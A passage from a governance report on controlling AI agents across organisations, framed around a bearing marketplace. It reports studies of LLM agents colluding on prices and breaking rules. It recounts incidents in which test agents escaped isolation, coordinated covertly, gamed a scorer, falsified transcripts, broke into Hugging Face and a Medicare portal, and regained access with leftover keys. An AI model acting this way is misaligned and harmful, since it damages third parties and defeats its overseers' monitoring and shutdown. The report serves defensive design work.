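An operator that punished agents for their messages alone would sometimes punish them for a plan that nobody carried out, and would miss agents that favour each other without saying anything suspicious. The researchers did find that monitoring a private channel can help. In 40 paired runs with agents instructed to collude, a second language model read the private messages and reported any coordination on the public channel. The pair's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The monitor could read every message, and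 a marketplace could do the same only if the suppliers' agents had no other way to communicate.

### Whether collusion outlasts its cause

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examines what happens after collusion has begun. Two agents repeatedly check each other's assessments of computer code. A rule allows an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of how the partner did it. The logs have at least 2,000 characters, but each message can carry only 200, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. However, an agent earns 10 points when its verdict on the work is correct, and accepting usually earns more than rejecting. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept.

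The study used GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. For each model, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs when both agents had accepted for the second time. Each pair then continued from its saved history under different conditions, for 1,325 runs in total. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents still accepted.

| Change after collusion has formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
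|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unverified acceptance costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unexplained penalty had no significant effect. This does not contradict the deterrence condition, because a 10-point penalty only cancels the reward for correctly accepting good work, and a larger one might have worked better. Still, an agent that only maximised its points would have had no reason to break the rule, and most of these agents kept breaking it. GPT-6-Luna responded much more strongly when a message explained what it had done wrong, so a marketplace should probably state the reason for a fine.

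Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy. When the reward had stopped, the remaining agent still accepted in 73 per cent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for Gemini, but the replacements never accepted, so there was no joint collusion. When the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, all 15 DeepSeek runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the replacement was a different model.

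The most reliable remedy was to change the rule that agents could not follow. When Cahyono let complete logs through the channel and planted faults in one agent's work, colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

These results come from one artificial game, and only from pairs that had already colluded. Cahyono also tried two market simulations, but new agents did not reliably compete in them, so there was no honest behaviour to compare with. For the bearing marketplace, the study is a reason to check an agent's stored memory after a violation. If only one of two colluding suppliers resets its agent, the other agent may draw it back into collusion.

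### What competition law covers

Under competition law, collusion is illegal mainly when firms have agreed to it. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only where there is a contract, combination or conspiracy. European Union law also covers "concerted practices", which can include rivals telling each other their pricing plans. Firms that agree to fix prices break these laws whether they carry out the plan by hand or with software.

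Shared pricing software raises a harder problem, because firms may coordinate through a supplier without talking to each other. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data on rents and leases, which its software used to recommend prices to all of them. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' non-public data to set current rents. It could still train its models on non-public data, but only if the data was at least 12 months old, and a court-appointed monitor would check its compliance. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

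A bearing marketplace would run a similar risk if it offered suppliers a pricing tool that drew on everyone's private orders. But in August 2025 a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels, holding that competitors do not restrain trade simply by each licensing the same pricing software.

California has gone further with a 2025 statute, Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more parties that relies on competitor data to recommend or influence prices or other commercial terms. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and forbids coercing someone into adopting its recommendation. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, since a plaintiff's complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

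A language model that two suppliers both use to react to each other's published prices might count as a common pricing algorithm. But the prohibitions do not apply if neither supplier has agreed to anything or coerced anyone. Federal and EU law have the same gap, because they generally let a firm watch its rivals and adapt to their prices, which is nearly all that the agents in the simulated price wars did.

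Banning high or parallel prices to close this gap could punish honest firms, since two suppliers may charge the same price because they buy the same steel. Courts would also have to decide what price the firms should have charged, and a firm could hardly know in advance whether its agent was breaking the law. Regulators can instead change the conditions that help firms to coordinate. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission made container shipping lines stop announcing non-binding plans to raise prices, without fining them, which left each line less certain of what the others would do.

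### Telling collusion from useful cooperation

Idowu and colleagues sort the methods people have used against collusion into five types. The last column of the table below applies each type to the bearing trade.

| Type | Example among human firms | Possible use in the bearing trade |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The EU fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Fine a supplier or restrict its agent's tools |
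| Leniency and whistleblowing | The truck maker MAN revealed that cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Waive the penalty for the first supplier to hand over its logs |
| Monitoring and auditing | Authorities screen bids for suspicious patterns | Compare price changes across all suppliers |
| Market design | Buyers use sealed bids | Stop suppliers from seeing one another's quotes |
| Governance | Bidders certify that they did not consult competitors | Have suppliers certify how they instruct their agents |

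Sealed bids are promising against tacit coordination because a supplier can cut its price without its rival noticing and retaliating. Idowu and colleagues expect leniency for those who confess to work particularly well against tacit collusion, since no agent could be sure that its partner would keep quiet. But a supplier whose agent has only followed public prices may have no agreement to confess.

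All five methods face the problem of distinguishing harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation, which Idowu and colleagues call the boundary problem. Two suppliers' agents might agree to share a lorry, which lowers costs, or to divide up their customers, which removes competition. In both cases an agent may write "you take Tuesday's order and I'll take Wednesday's". Nakamura and colleagues give an example from a private channel in which one agent tells another which task it plans to take, so that they don't both do it. Penalising every sign of coordination would discourage this kind of help.

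The marketplace operator can settle some cases in advance by listing what suppliers may coordinate. For instance, it could let their agents discuss delivery slots but not prices, customers or planned output. In other cases, the operator can ask who gains. Sharing a lorry can benefit both the suppliers and the manufacturer, whereas dividing up customers helps the suppliers but harms the manufacturer.

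Another approach is to check whether agents punish rivals for cutting prices. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) treats this enforcement as the defining feature of collusion and tests for it directly, instead of relying on high prices or agents' written reasoning. An operator could apply the idea by running copies of the selling agents in a sandbox and making one cut its price. If the other starts a price war and then returns to the old price once its rival does, that points to collusion. A single matching cut would be weak evidence, since honest competitors also match prices. The suppliers would have to lend copies of their agents for the test.

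Even a good test for collusion needs data from the whole market. The marketplace operator can compare prices on its own platform but not those that suppliers offer elsewhere. A competition authority can demand records from several marketplaces, but it usually does so after it suspects collusion. Collecting the data also creates a risk, because suppliers who saw each other's private quotes would find it easier to collude. The operator would need to keep those quotes away from suppliers and out of any pricing tool it sells them.

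## How can a misbehaving agent be stopped once it acts across several organisations?

Revoking an agent's authority works between firms only if the party about to accept the agent's order learns of the revocation in time. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that cut its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. Neither the agent nor the seller learned of the change before the deal closed.

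### Three ways to make a new limit take effect

Suppose the manufacturer makes the same change while its buying agent is bargaining over bearings. The marketplace's authorisation server has issued the agent a token containing its limit.

If tokens last only 15 minutes, the agent soon has to fetch a new one with the lower limit, and the supplier's software will then reject a $15,000 order. In a negotiation that lasts for days, this would usually be quick enough. Until the old token expires, though, the supplier will go on accepting it:

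actions after the change = actions per minute × minutes until refusal

An agent that takes 20 actions a minute on a token with 15 minutes left can take 300 more. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, also count the time that news of a change takes to spread:

exposure = v × (TTL + δ)

Here v is the rate of action, TTL is the token's full lifetime and δ is the delay. If the manufacturer's change takes two minutes to reach the authorisation server, the server may issue a new 15-minute token just before the change arrives. The agent could then take up to 340 actions. One-minute tokens would reduce this to 60, but the agent would have to stop work whenever the server was down for more than a minute.

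The number of actions an agent takes is only a rough guide to the harm, because a single order can break the manufacturer's new limit while 300 price enquiries may do no damage. A shared spending counter would cap the loss in dollars however fast the agent worked.

The supplier's software could instead check the token with the authorisation server before accepting each order, so that the new limit would apply to the next order. But if the server doesn't respond, the supplier has to choose between turning away honest customers and accepting orders that the manufacturer may have forbidden. A sensible compromise is to check only the actions that commit money or release data. Reid and colleagues also suggest that the buying agent confirm its authority just before it closes a deal.

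Under the third remedy, the authorisation server notifies the supplier as soon as the limit changes. The table compares the three remedies for an agent that takes 20 actions a minute.

| Remedy | Time until refusal | Further actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute tokens | Up to 15 minutes after the server learns of the change | Up to 300 | The old token works until it expires |
| A check at every use | The next action | None, except any already past the check | Every action depends on the server |
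| A notice that arrives in 10 seconds | 10 seconds | About three | The supplier must receive the notice and act on it |

Firms can combine them. If a notice gets lost, a short token lifetime still limits the exposure.

### Sending notices between companies

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending security notices between organisations. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final version in September 2025, together with a companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines the types of notice. In the bearing trade, a change of limit would take four steps:

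1. The supplier's software subscribes to notices from the marketplace's authorisation server.
2. When the manufacturer changes the limit, the server writes a signed notice that identifies the buying agent's token and states the new value.
3. The server pushes the notice to the supplier, or the supplier's software collects it at its next poll. The supplier's software acknowledges receipt.
4. The supplier's software finds the token and applies the new limit.

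*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a "token claims change" event and a "session revoked" event. The manufacturer could use the first to tell the supplier that an agent's limit has been reduced, and the second to cut the agent off completely. A notice can give both the time of the change and the time it was sent, so the supplier can identify any orders it accepted in between.

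A CAEP notice gives the receiver information it can use to reduce access but doesn't enforce anything, so a manufacturer that needs a supplier to react within a minute should put that in a contract. The firms must also agree on a name for the spending limit, because CAEP doesn't define one. A draft of the framework from the OpenID Foundation (2024) required a receiver to discard any notice whose subject included a critical element that the receiver couldn't process, so a supplier whose software didn't recognise how a notice identified an agent would have discarded the notice.

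Support for changed limits may also lag behind support for full withdrawal. The use cases in the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) cover revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer comply with policy. A product could therefore meet the profile without handling a lower spending limit. A presentation at FOSDEM, a conference on open-source software, lists Apple, SailPoint and Thales among the companies that support Shared Signals. The list draws on product documentation and a survey of participants in a compatibility test, so it doesn't show how many firms exchange notices about AI agents.

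Even a notice that arrives immediately may not stop work already under way. Zhou and Zhang point out that a second agent can continue after the first has changed its plan, and that a copy of data can remain after access to the original is lost. An agent may also repeat an action because it doesn't know whether the first attempt succeeded. If the buying agent has already passed its order to an outside sourcing agent, the manufacturer has to withdraw the sourcing agent's authority too.

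### Withdrawing one link in a network of agents

Suppose two of the manufacturer's agents use the same sourcing agent. The buying agent asks it to find bearings for new pumps, and a repairs agent asks it to find spare parts. The sourcing agent delegates deliveries to a freight agent at another firm. The purchasing department then ends the buying agent's arrangement with the sourcing agent.

A common approach, called a tree cascade, revokes the agent at the end of the withdrawn link and every agent below it. This would cut off the sourcing agent and the freight agent, although the repairs agent still needs both. Another approach revokes only the agents in the manufacturer's own records. If the sourcing agent had no other customer, the freight agent at the other firm could then keep its authority even though no one still authorises it to act.

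Liu and colleagues propose a rule that avoids both errors. They draw each agent as a point and each delegation as an arrow, starting from trusted sources such as the manufacturer's departments. Let G be the whole network and reach(G) all the agents that someone can reach from a trusted source by following the arrows. If the manufacturer withdraws link e, the agents that lose authority are

lost(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

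An agent thus keeps its authority as long as one valid path to it survives. In the example, the rule gives these results:

| Withdrawn link | Agents that lose authority |
|---|---|
| Purchasing department to buying agent | The buying agent |
| Buying agent to sourcing agent | None |
| Buying agent to sourcing agent, and repairs agent to sourcing agent | The sourcing agent and the freight agent |

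The last row shows why software has to process simultaneous withdrawals together. If it considers each link separately, it finds a surviving path both times and revokes nobody. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawn links in randomly generated networks. Processing the links one by one missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of cases.

They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and found agents with more than one source of authority in 13 of them. They then simulated withdrawing individual links. In all 320 cases where an agent had another valid path, their rule preserved its access and the tree cascade removed it. In another 880 cases, some of the agents that should have lost authority were at another firm, and a cascade confined to one firm missed agents every time. These results follow largely from the definitions.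 The workflows were real software running on tasks the researchers controlled, so they don't show how often firms' agents share delegates in practice.

A supplier can check the result without asking a central server. Each firm signs the delegations it makes and a list of those its own agents have accepted, which exposes anyone who tries to hide a surviving path. Checking the signatures took about half a second for a network of 2,000 agents. The design doesn't cover firms that sign contradictory records, and it relies on other systems to deliver notices.

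### When one surviving path is enough

The rule suits withdrawals that concern a relationship between two parties. For example, if the pump project has ended, the repairs agent should still be able to use the sourcing agent.

It leaves a gap when access is withdrawn because of the sourcing agent's own behaviour. An attacker who controls that agent keeps its access through the repairs agent, so the manufacturer needs to revoke the sourcing agent itself and every path that leads to it. Liu and colleagues accept that broader revocation is appropriate in cases such as a stolen key.

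The rule is also wrong when an agent needs several approvals at once. If the manufacturer requires both purchasing and finance to authorise any order above $10,000, withdrawing either approval should block the order, but the one-path rule would still allow it. Liu and colleagues exclude such policies, along with those that require a certain number of approvals from a larger group.

The sourcing agent could also use its surviving authority to finish the cancelled work, for example by presenting the repairs agent's token to order bearings for the pump project. To prevent this, the token has to state its purpose, and the supplier's software has to reject orders that don't match that purpose.

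### Slowing or halting many agents at once

Revocation requires someone to know which agent to stop. A marketplace can also limit the damage before anyone knows, by slowing every agent down.

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. An agent whose token expires in 15 minutes can take 300 more actions at a limit of 20 a minute, and 30 at a limit of two. But a firm with 100 agents could still take 3,000 actions at the lower limit, so the operator also needs a limit for each principal.

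A clearance period delays the moment when an order becomes binding. In the changed-limit example, a two-hour period would have given the company a chance to cancel. The drawback is that the supplier must either hold stock for an order that may be cancelled or wait before starting work. A clearance period also can't undo the release of confidential data.

Transaction delays protect the market as a whole. Reid and colleagues describe a seller that cuts its price slightly, causing many buying agents to switch to it at once. The seller raises its price in response to the surge, and the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which does the same. A mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market would slow this cycle and give people time to react.

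A circuit breaker automatically restricts many agents when a measure of their combined activity crosses a threshold. Reid and colleagues suggest several levels, from rate limits to a pause of the whole system. They base the idea on stock market trading halts, which have a mixed record.

Under US rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13 per cent fall stops it again, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day. Trading halted at the first threshold on four days in March 2020, and the market did not reach the second on any of them. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading as intended. But nobody could observe how trading would have gone on those days without the halts, and the exchanges were judging a system they helped to run.

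China had a much worse experience with circuit breakers in January 2016. Its rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. Prices crossed both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the system. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the next halt. Software agents that knew a marketplace's threshold could do the same within seconds. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the trigger secret for circuit breakers that protect a shared resource, although this would make it harder for honest firms to plan.

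Halts also have to cover every place where trading can continue. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading contributed to a sudden fall that briefly cut the value of US shares by about $1 trillion. After the main futures exchange paused trading in one contract for five seconds, the contract's price stopped falling and began to recover. But individual shares traded on several exchanges that had no common rule for pausing them, and a few sold for a cent. US regulators later required the exchanges to pause trading in a share at the same time.

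The operator of the bearing marketplace could halt all orders on its own platform, but it could not stop the same agents from trading by email or on a rival platform. No regulator can order the other operators to halt trading too. The operators may also lack an agreed measure for triggering a joint halt, because each sees only its own orders. In an open environment, a firm can pause its own agents and refuse requests from others, but it cannot stop other firms' agents from trading with each other.

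Restarting is harder as well. An order to buy shares can usually wait 15 minutes without physical consequences, but if a halt interrupts the bearing agents halfway through a delivery, a lorry may arrive at a warehouse that has no permission to release the goods. The operator would do better to block new orders and let existing deliveries finish.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

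OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, each published an account in August. OpenAI's was a technical report, and METR's, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), presented the findings of two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the dates of the alerts and shutdowns below come from OpenAI.

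| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin to leave one another messages in an internal software store. An OpenAI team notices some of this and some forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run but advise that nobody needs to stop it. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the software store. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
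| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board and reach the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's working systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI raises another alert. |
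| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the incident, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests. |

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

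Stopping the most active agent would probably not have stopped the attack. That agent sent about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and it had taken over from an earlier organiser. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. The attack wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, eight days before OpenAI linked them to the break-in. METR could not establish why so many runs ended then.

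METR's findings are limited. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material because there was too much for three people. They also found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the agent transcripts they evaluated, so a firm that relies on agents' own records to monitor them may miss what the agents did.

### Who could stop what

OpenAI had the power to stop every agent involved, and the alerts on 27 June and 5 July gave it reasons to do so. Its staff restricted the software store on 5 and 6 July, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet understand that the agents were cooperating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

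Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, and had already replaced two of the ones OpenAI later found, but it could not control the agents. The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident only when they compared evidence. The agents had also used an account at an unnamed storage company and an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud platform. Each of those companies could at most close off its own service.

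Even after OpenAI acted, a full shutdown took days. On 20 July its staff disabled 311 parts of the software store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that the whole family of internal models was shut down, but it found and stopped one more copy on 29 July. The agents had also left signing keys behind, and on 19 July agents running on a different model found such a key and used it to regain administrator access. Revoking existing tokens doesn't stop an agent that can sign new ones, so a firm must replace the keys too.

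The episode suggests that the exposure formula should include the time a firm takes to recognise a problem. The formula currently starts when someone decides to withdraw an agent's authority, but twelve days passed between the agents reaching the internet and OpenAI stopping the tests. With a delay that long, it hardly matters whether a token lasts one minute or 15.

### How far the case applies to several organisations

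All the agents belonged to one developer. They ran on an internal research model or on GPT-5.6 Sol, used the same software store and had a common interest in fooling the same scorer. The case shows that such agents can coordinate without instructions, even when their developer intends to keep them apart. It provides little evidence about whether a manufacturer's agent and a supplier's agent, built by different companies and with opposing interests, would also coordinate without instructions.

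It also doesn't show how often this happens. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, though this is the company's own measurement on one kind of task.

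The case suggests that, whoever built the agents, a ban on messages between them is only as effective as the control over everything they can all write to. OpenAI provided the software store for installing programs, but agents used it to post messages to each other. On the bearing marketplace, agents could use product descriptions or order remarks in the same way. The operator would have to restrict those fields as well as the official message channel, and look for patterns across all the agents that use them.

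Stopping the agents would probably be harder if they came from several developers. OpenAI could end every run on its own authority. If agents from ten firms had attacked Hugging Face together, Hugging Face would have had to identify all ten firms and persuade each to act. Reid and colleagues recommend that firms in a shared environment report incidents to one another and agree in advance on a joint response plan for data leaks. For the bearing marketplace, a similar plan could name a person at each firm who can shut down its agents at any hour, and let the operator suspend all of a firm's agents if that person doesn't answer.

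## Who answers in contract and law for what agents do across boundaries?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue the buying agent or make it pay for bearings. If it places a bad order, the dispute is between the manufacturer and the supplier, and the first issue is whether the order binds the manufacturer.

### How two agents make a contract

Nearly every US state has adopted a version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, drafted in 1999. Under Ohio's version, which Trellis' *Section 1306.13 Automated transaction contracts terms* reproduces, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms.

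The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a fuller set of rules in July 2024, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. It is a template for national laws and has no force until a country enacts it. The text and guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published apply to an order from the buying agent as follows:

1. A court may not refuse to enforce the contract solely because no person reviewed what the software did (article 5).
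2. If the parties have agreed on a way to decide whose action the order is, for example by accepting a marketplace's rules, that agreement applies. Otherwise, the order counts as the action of the person who used the software for that purpose (article 7).
3. The manufacturer cannot deny that the order was its own merely because the outcome was unexpected (also article 7).
4. The supplier may not rely on the order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it (article 8).

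Article 8 covers errors caused by third-party interference, which could include a prompt injection. It is optional, since many countries already have rules on mistaken contracts. Under Article 10, a firm can't escape the consequences of breaking a law on the sole ground that it used an automated system.

### An order that nobody wanted

The table gives the likely result for four bad orders if a country has enacted all four articles and the marketplace's rules don't cover mistakes. No court has yet ruled on cases like these.

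| What the buying agent does | What the supplier can tell | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Places four orders, totalling about $64,650, because the first delivery is unconfirmed | A regular customer is buying more than usual | The orders bind the manufacturer, whose own reordering rule made them foreseeable |
| Agrees to pay $15,000 after the manufacturer cut its limit to $10,000 | Nothing, because the supplier never saw the limit | The order binds the manufacturer |
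| Does the same, but attaches a token that states the new limit | The order exceeds the agent's authority | The manufacturer can probably refuse |
| Orders 50,000 bearings instead of the usual 500 | The quantity is almost certainly a mistake | The manufacturer can probably refuse |

The second and third orders differ only in what the supplier could see. A limit attached to the agent, where the supplier can see it, can therefore help the manufacturer in court even if the supplier's software failed to enforce it.

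The last two results are uncertain because of the first condition in article 8. Language models are known to make mistakes, so the supplier could argue that anyone who uses one should expect a wrong quantity now and then. If courts accepted this argument, article 8 would rarely help the user of an agent. The manufacturer would reply that the test applies to this particular order, viewed in light of the firms' past dealings.

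It is also unclear how far the law on human agents applies to AI agents. A firm is generally bound when its employee exceeds a private spending limit, if the firm led the other side to believe the employee had authority. UNCITRAL's guide treats automated systems as tools with no will of their own, but leaves the law of agency in place. A manufacturer that did not disclose its AI agent's spending limit would usually be bound under either approach.

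The second condition of article 8 depends on what the supplier knew, which is hard to establish when only its software read the order. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the firm successfully sued it for breach of contract. Because the program only followed fixed rules, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing it, and the majority found no knowledge of a mistake.

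That reasoning is hard to apply to a selling agent built on a language model, because no programmer wrote its response to a given order. Its log might contain the words "this quantity looks like an error" and then show that it accepted the order. A court would have to decide whether this amounts to knowledge on the supplier's part. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on a party's state of mind but left the matter to judges.

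### What a participation agreement can require

The marketplace can settle many of these points in advance, because the Model Law gives priority to what the parties have agreed. A participation agreement is the contract that every firm signs before its agents may trade. For the bearing trade, it could include these terms:

- **Conduct:** Each agent identifies its principal, states its spending limit and confirms quantity, price and arrival date before an order becomes binding.
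- **Mistakes:** A firm may cancel an order more than ten times its usual size within two hours, if it pays the supplier's costs so far.
- **Disputes:** Both firms hand over the relevant log entries within three days, and a named arbitrator decides within ten.
- **Incidents:** A firm that suspects its agent has harmed another member tells that member within 24 hours, even if it doesn't yet have all the facts.
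- **Testing:** No agent trades until it has passed a joint test, and its owner reports any change of model or instructions.

For a joint test, each firm could connect a copy of its agent to a sandbox run by the marketplace operator. The agents would trade with simulated money while the operator introduced faults, such as a lost delivery confirmation or a hostile instruction in a catalogue. The operator would then check the combined result, such as whether the manufacturer ended up with four times the bearings it needed. The firms could keep their models and prompts private because the operator would need to see only messages and orders.

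A handful of clean runs would prove little, because a language-model agent can behave differently each time. If a fault appears in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in n runs is

(1 − p)^n

A fault that appears in 5 per cent of runs has a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in 20 test runs. The operator would need 59 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The results would also apply only to the versions tested, so the agreement has to cover later changes.

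Standard terms are still at an early stage. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set for the European Law Institute, written in collaboration with UNCITRAL, but the institute had not approved the May 2026 version. No published comparison shows whether marketplaces with such agreements have fewer failures, so the case for them rests on argument and on experience with human traders.

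Platforms' current terms mostly deal with whether agents are allowed at all. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has prohibited agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay gives permission. Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on 20 September 2026. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the conditions of use they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's objections that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the assistant cannot see users' passwords.

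### The user's permission and the platform's permission

When a clerk lets an agent use the clerk's marketplace account, the agent has the clerk's permission but not the marketplace's. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is about this difference. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop on the user's behalf. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's launch that the agent was not authorised to use its store, and sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law.

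In 2016, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before Amazon's case against Perplexity. In March 2026, a district judge applied it and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon.

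The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) noted that the Comet browser contacts Amazon from the user's computer. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon directly. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read that word to mean a person. It therefore held that the user accesses Amazon with the agent as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity did so. The court was also reluctant to extend a criminal law to a new situation, partly because ordinary users might then face charges for helping Perplexity.

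The ruling does not give agents a right of access. The court stated in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. It also left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds or on different facts. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* therefore advises platforms that they may have to rely on their terms and technical measures.

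Amazon's terms bind the customers who accepted them, so the company may have a clear claim only against people it wants to keep as customers. A technical block works only if the site can recognise the agent, and Perplexity had chosen not to send the text that would have identified its agent to Amazon.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court rejected another bid by Amazon on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported the latest ruling on 1 December: a federal judge in California cut some of the new claims but let those about iPhones and iPads proceed. Amazon still has to prove these claims, which may test whether Perplexity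 controls some versions of its agent closely enough to count as the party that enters Amazon's computers.

People who favour open access argue that shoppers should be free to choose their own AI agent, and the appeals court agreed that a ban would reduce consumer choice. Amazon also sells its own AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to keep rivals out. Amazon replies that businesses should be able to decide whether to deal with an outside service, as restaurants do with delivery apps. For a manufacturer, the practical lesson is to get permission from the marketplace as well as the clerk.

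### Notification and the Medicare portal

Contracts don't help when an agent harms an organisation that has no agreement with the agent's operator. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read internal program files and settings, and wrote a test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

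Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in November. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after reviewing past agent runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. |
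| 11 September | Agency staff find the email during a daily check. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs the national cyber agency and takes the portal offline. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident. |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

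OpenAI does not appear to have missed a legal deadline, because no Australian law clearly set one for it. Australia's data breach scheme covers personal information and requires the organisation holding it to report a breach, so the scheme did not apply to an intruder that found no personal information. A briefing for the minister on 18 September stated that the incident had no regulatory implications. The government has since begun to consider mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a requirement. A taskforce is separately examining whether anyone committed an offence.

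OpenAI published its voluntary policy six days after emailing the agency. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the policy puts incidents that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", and OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of them as soon as possible. Even when there is a public notice, the affected organisation should be told directly.

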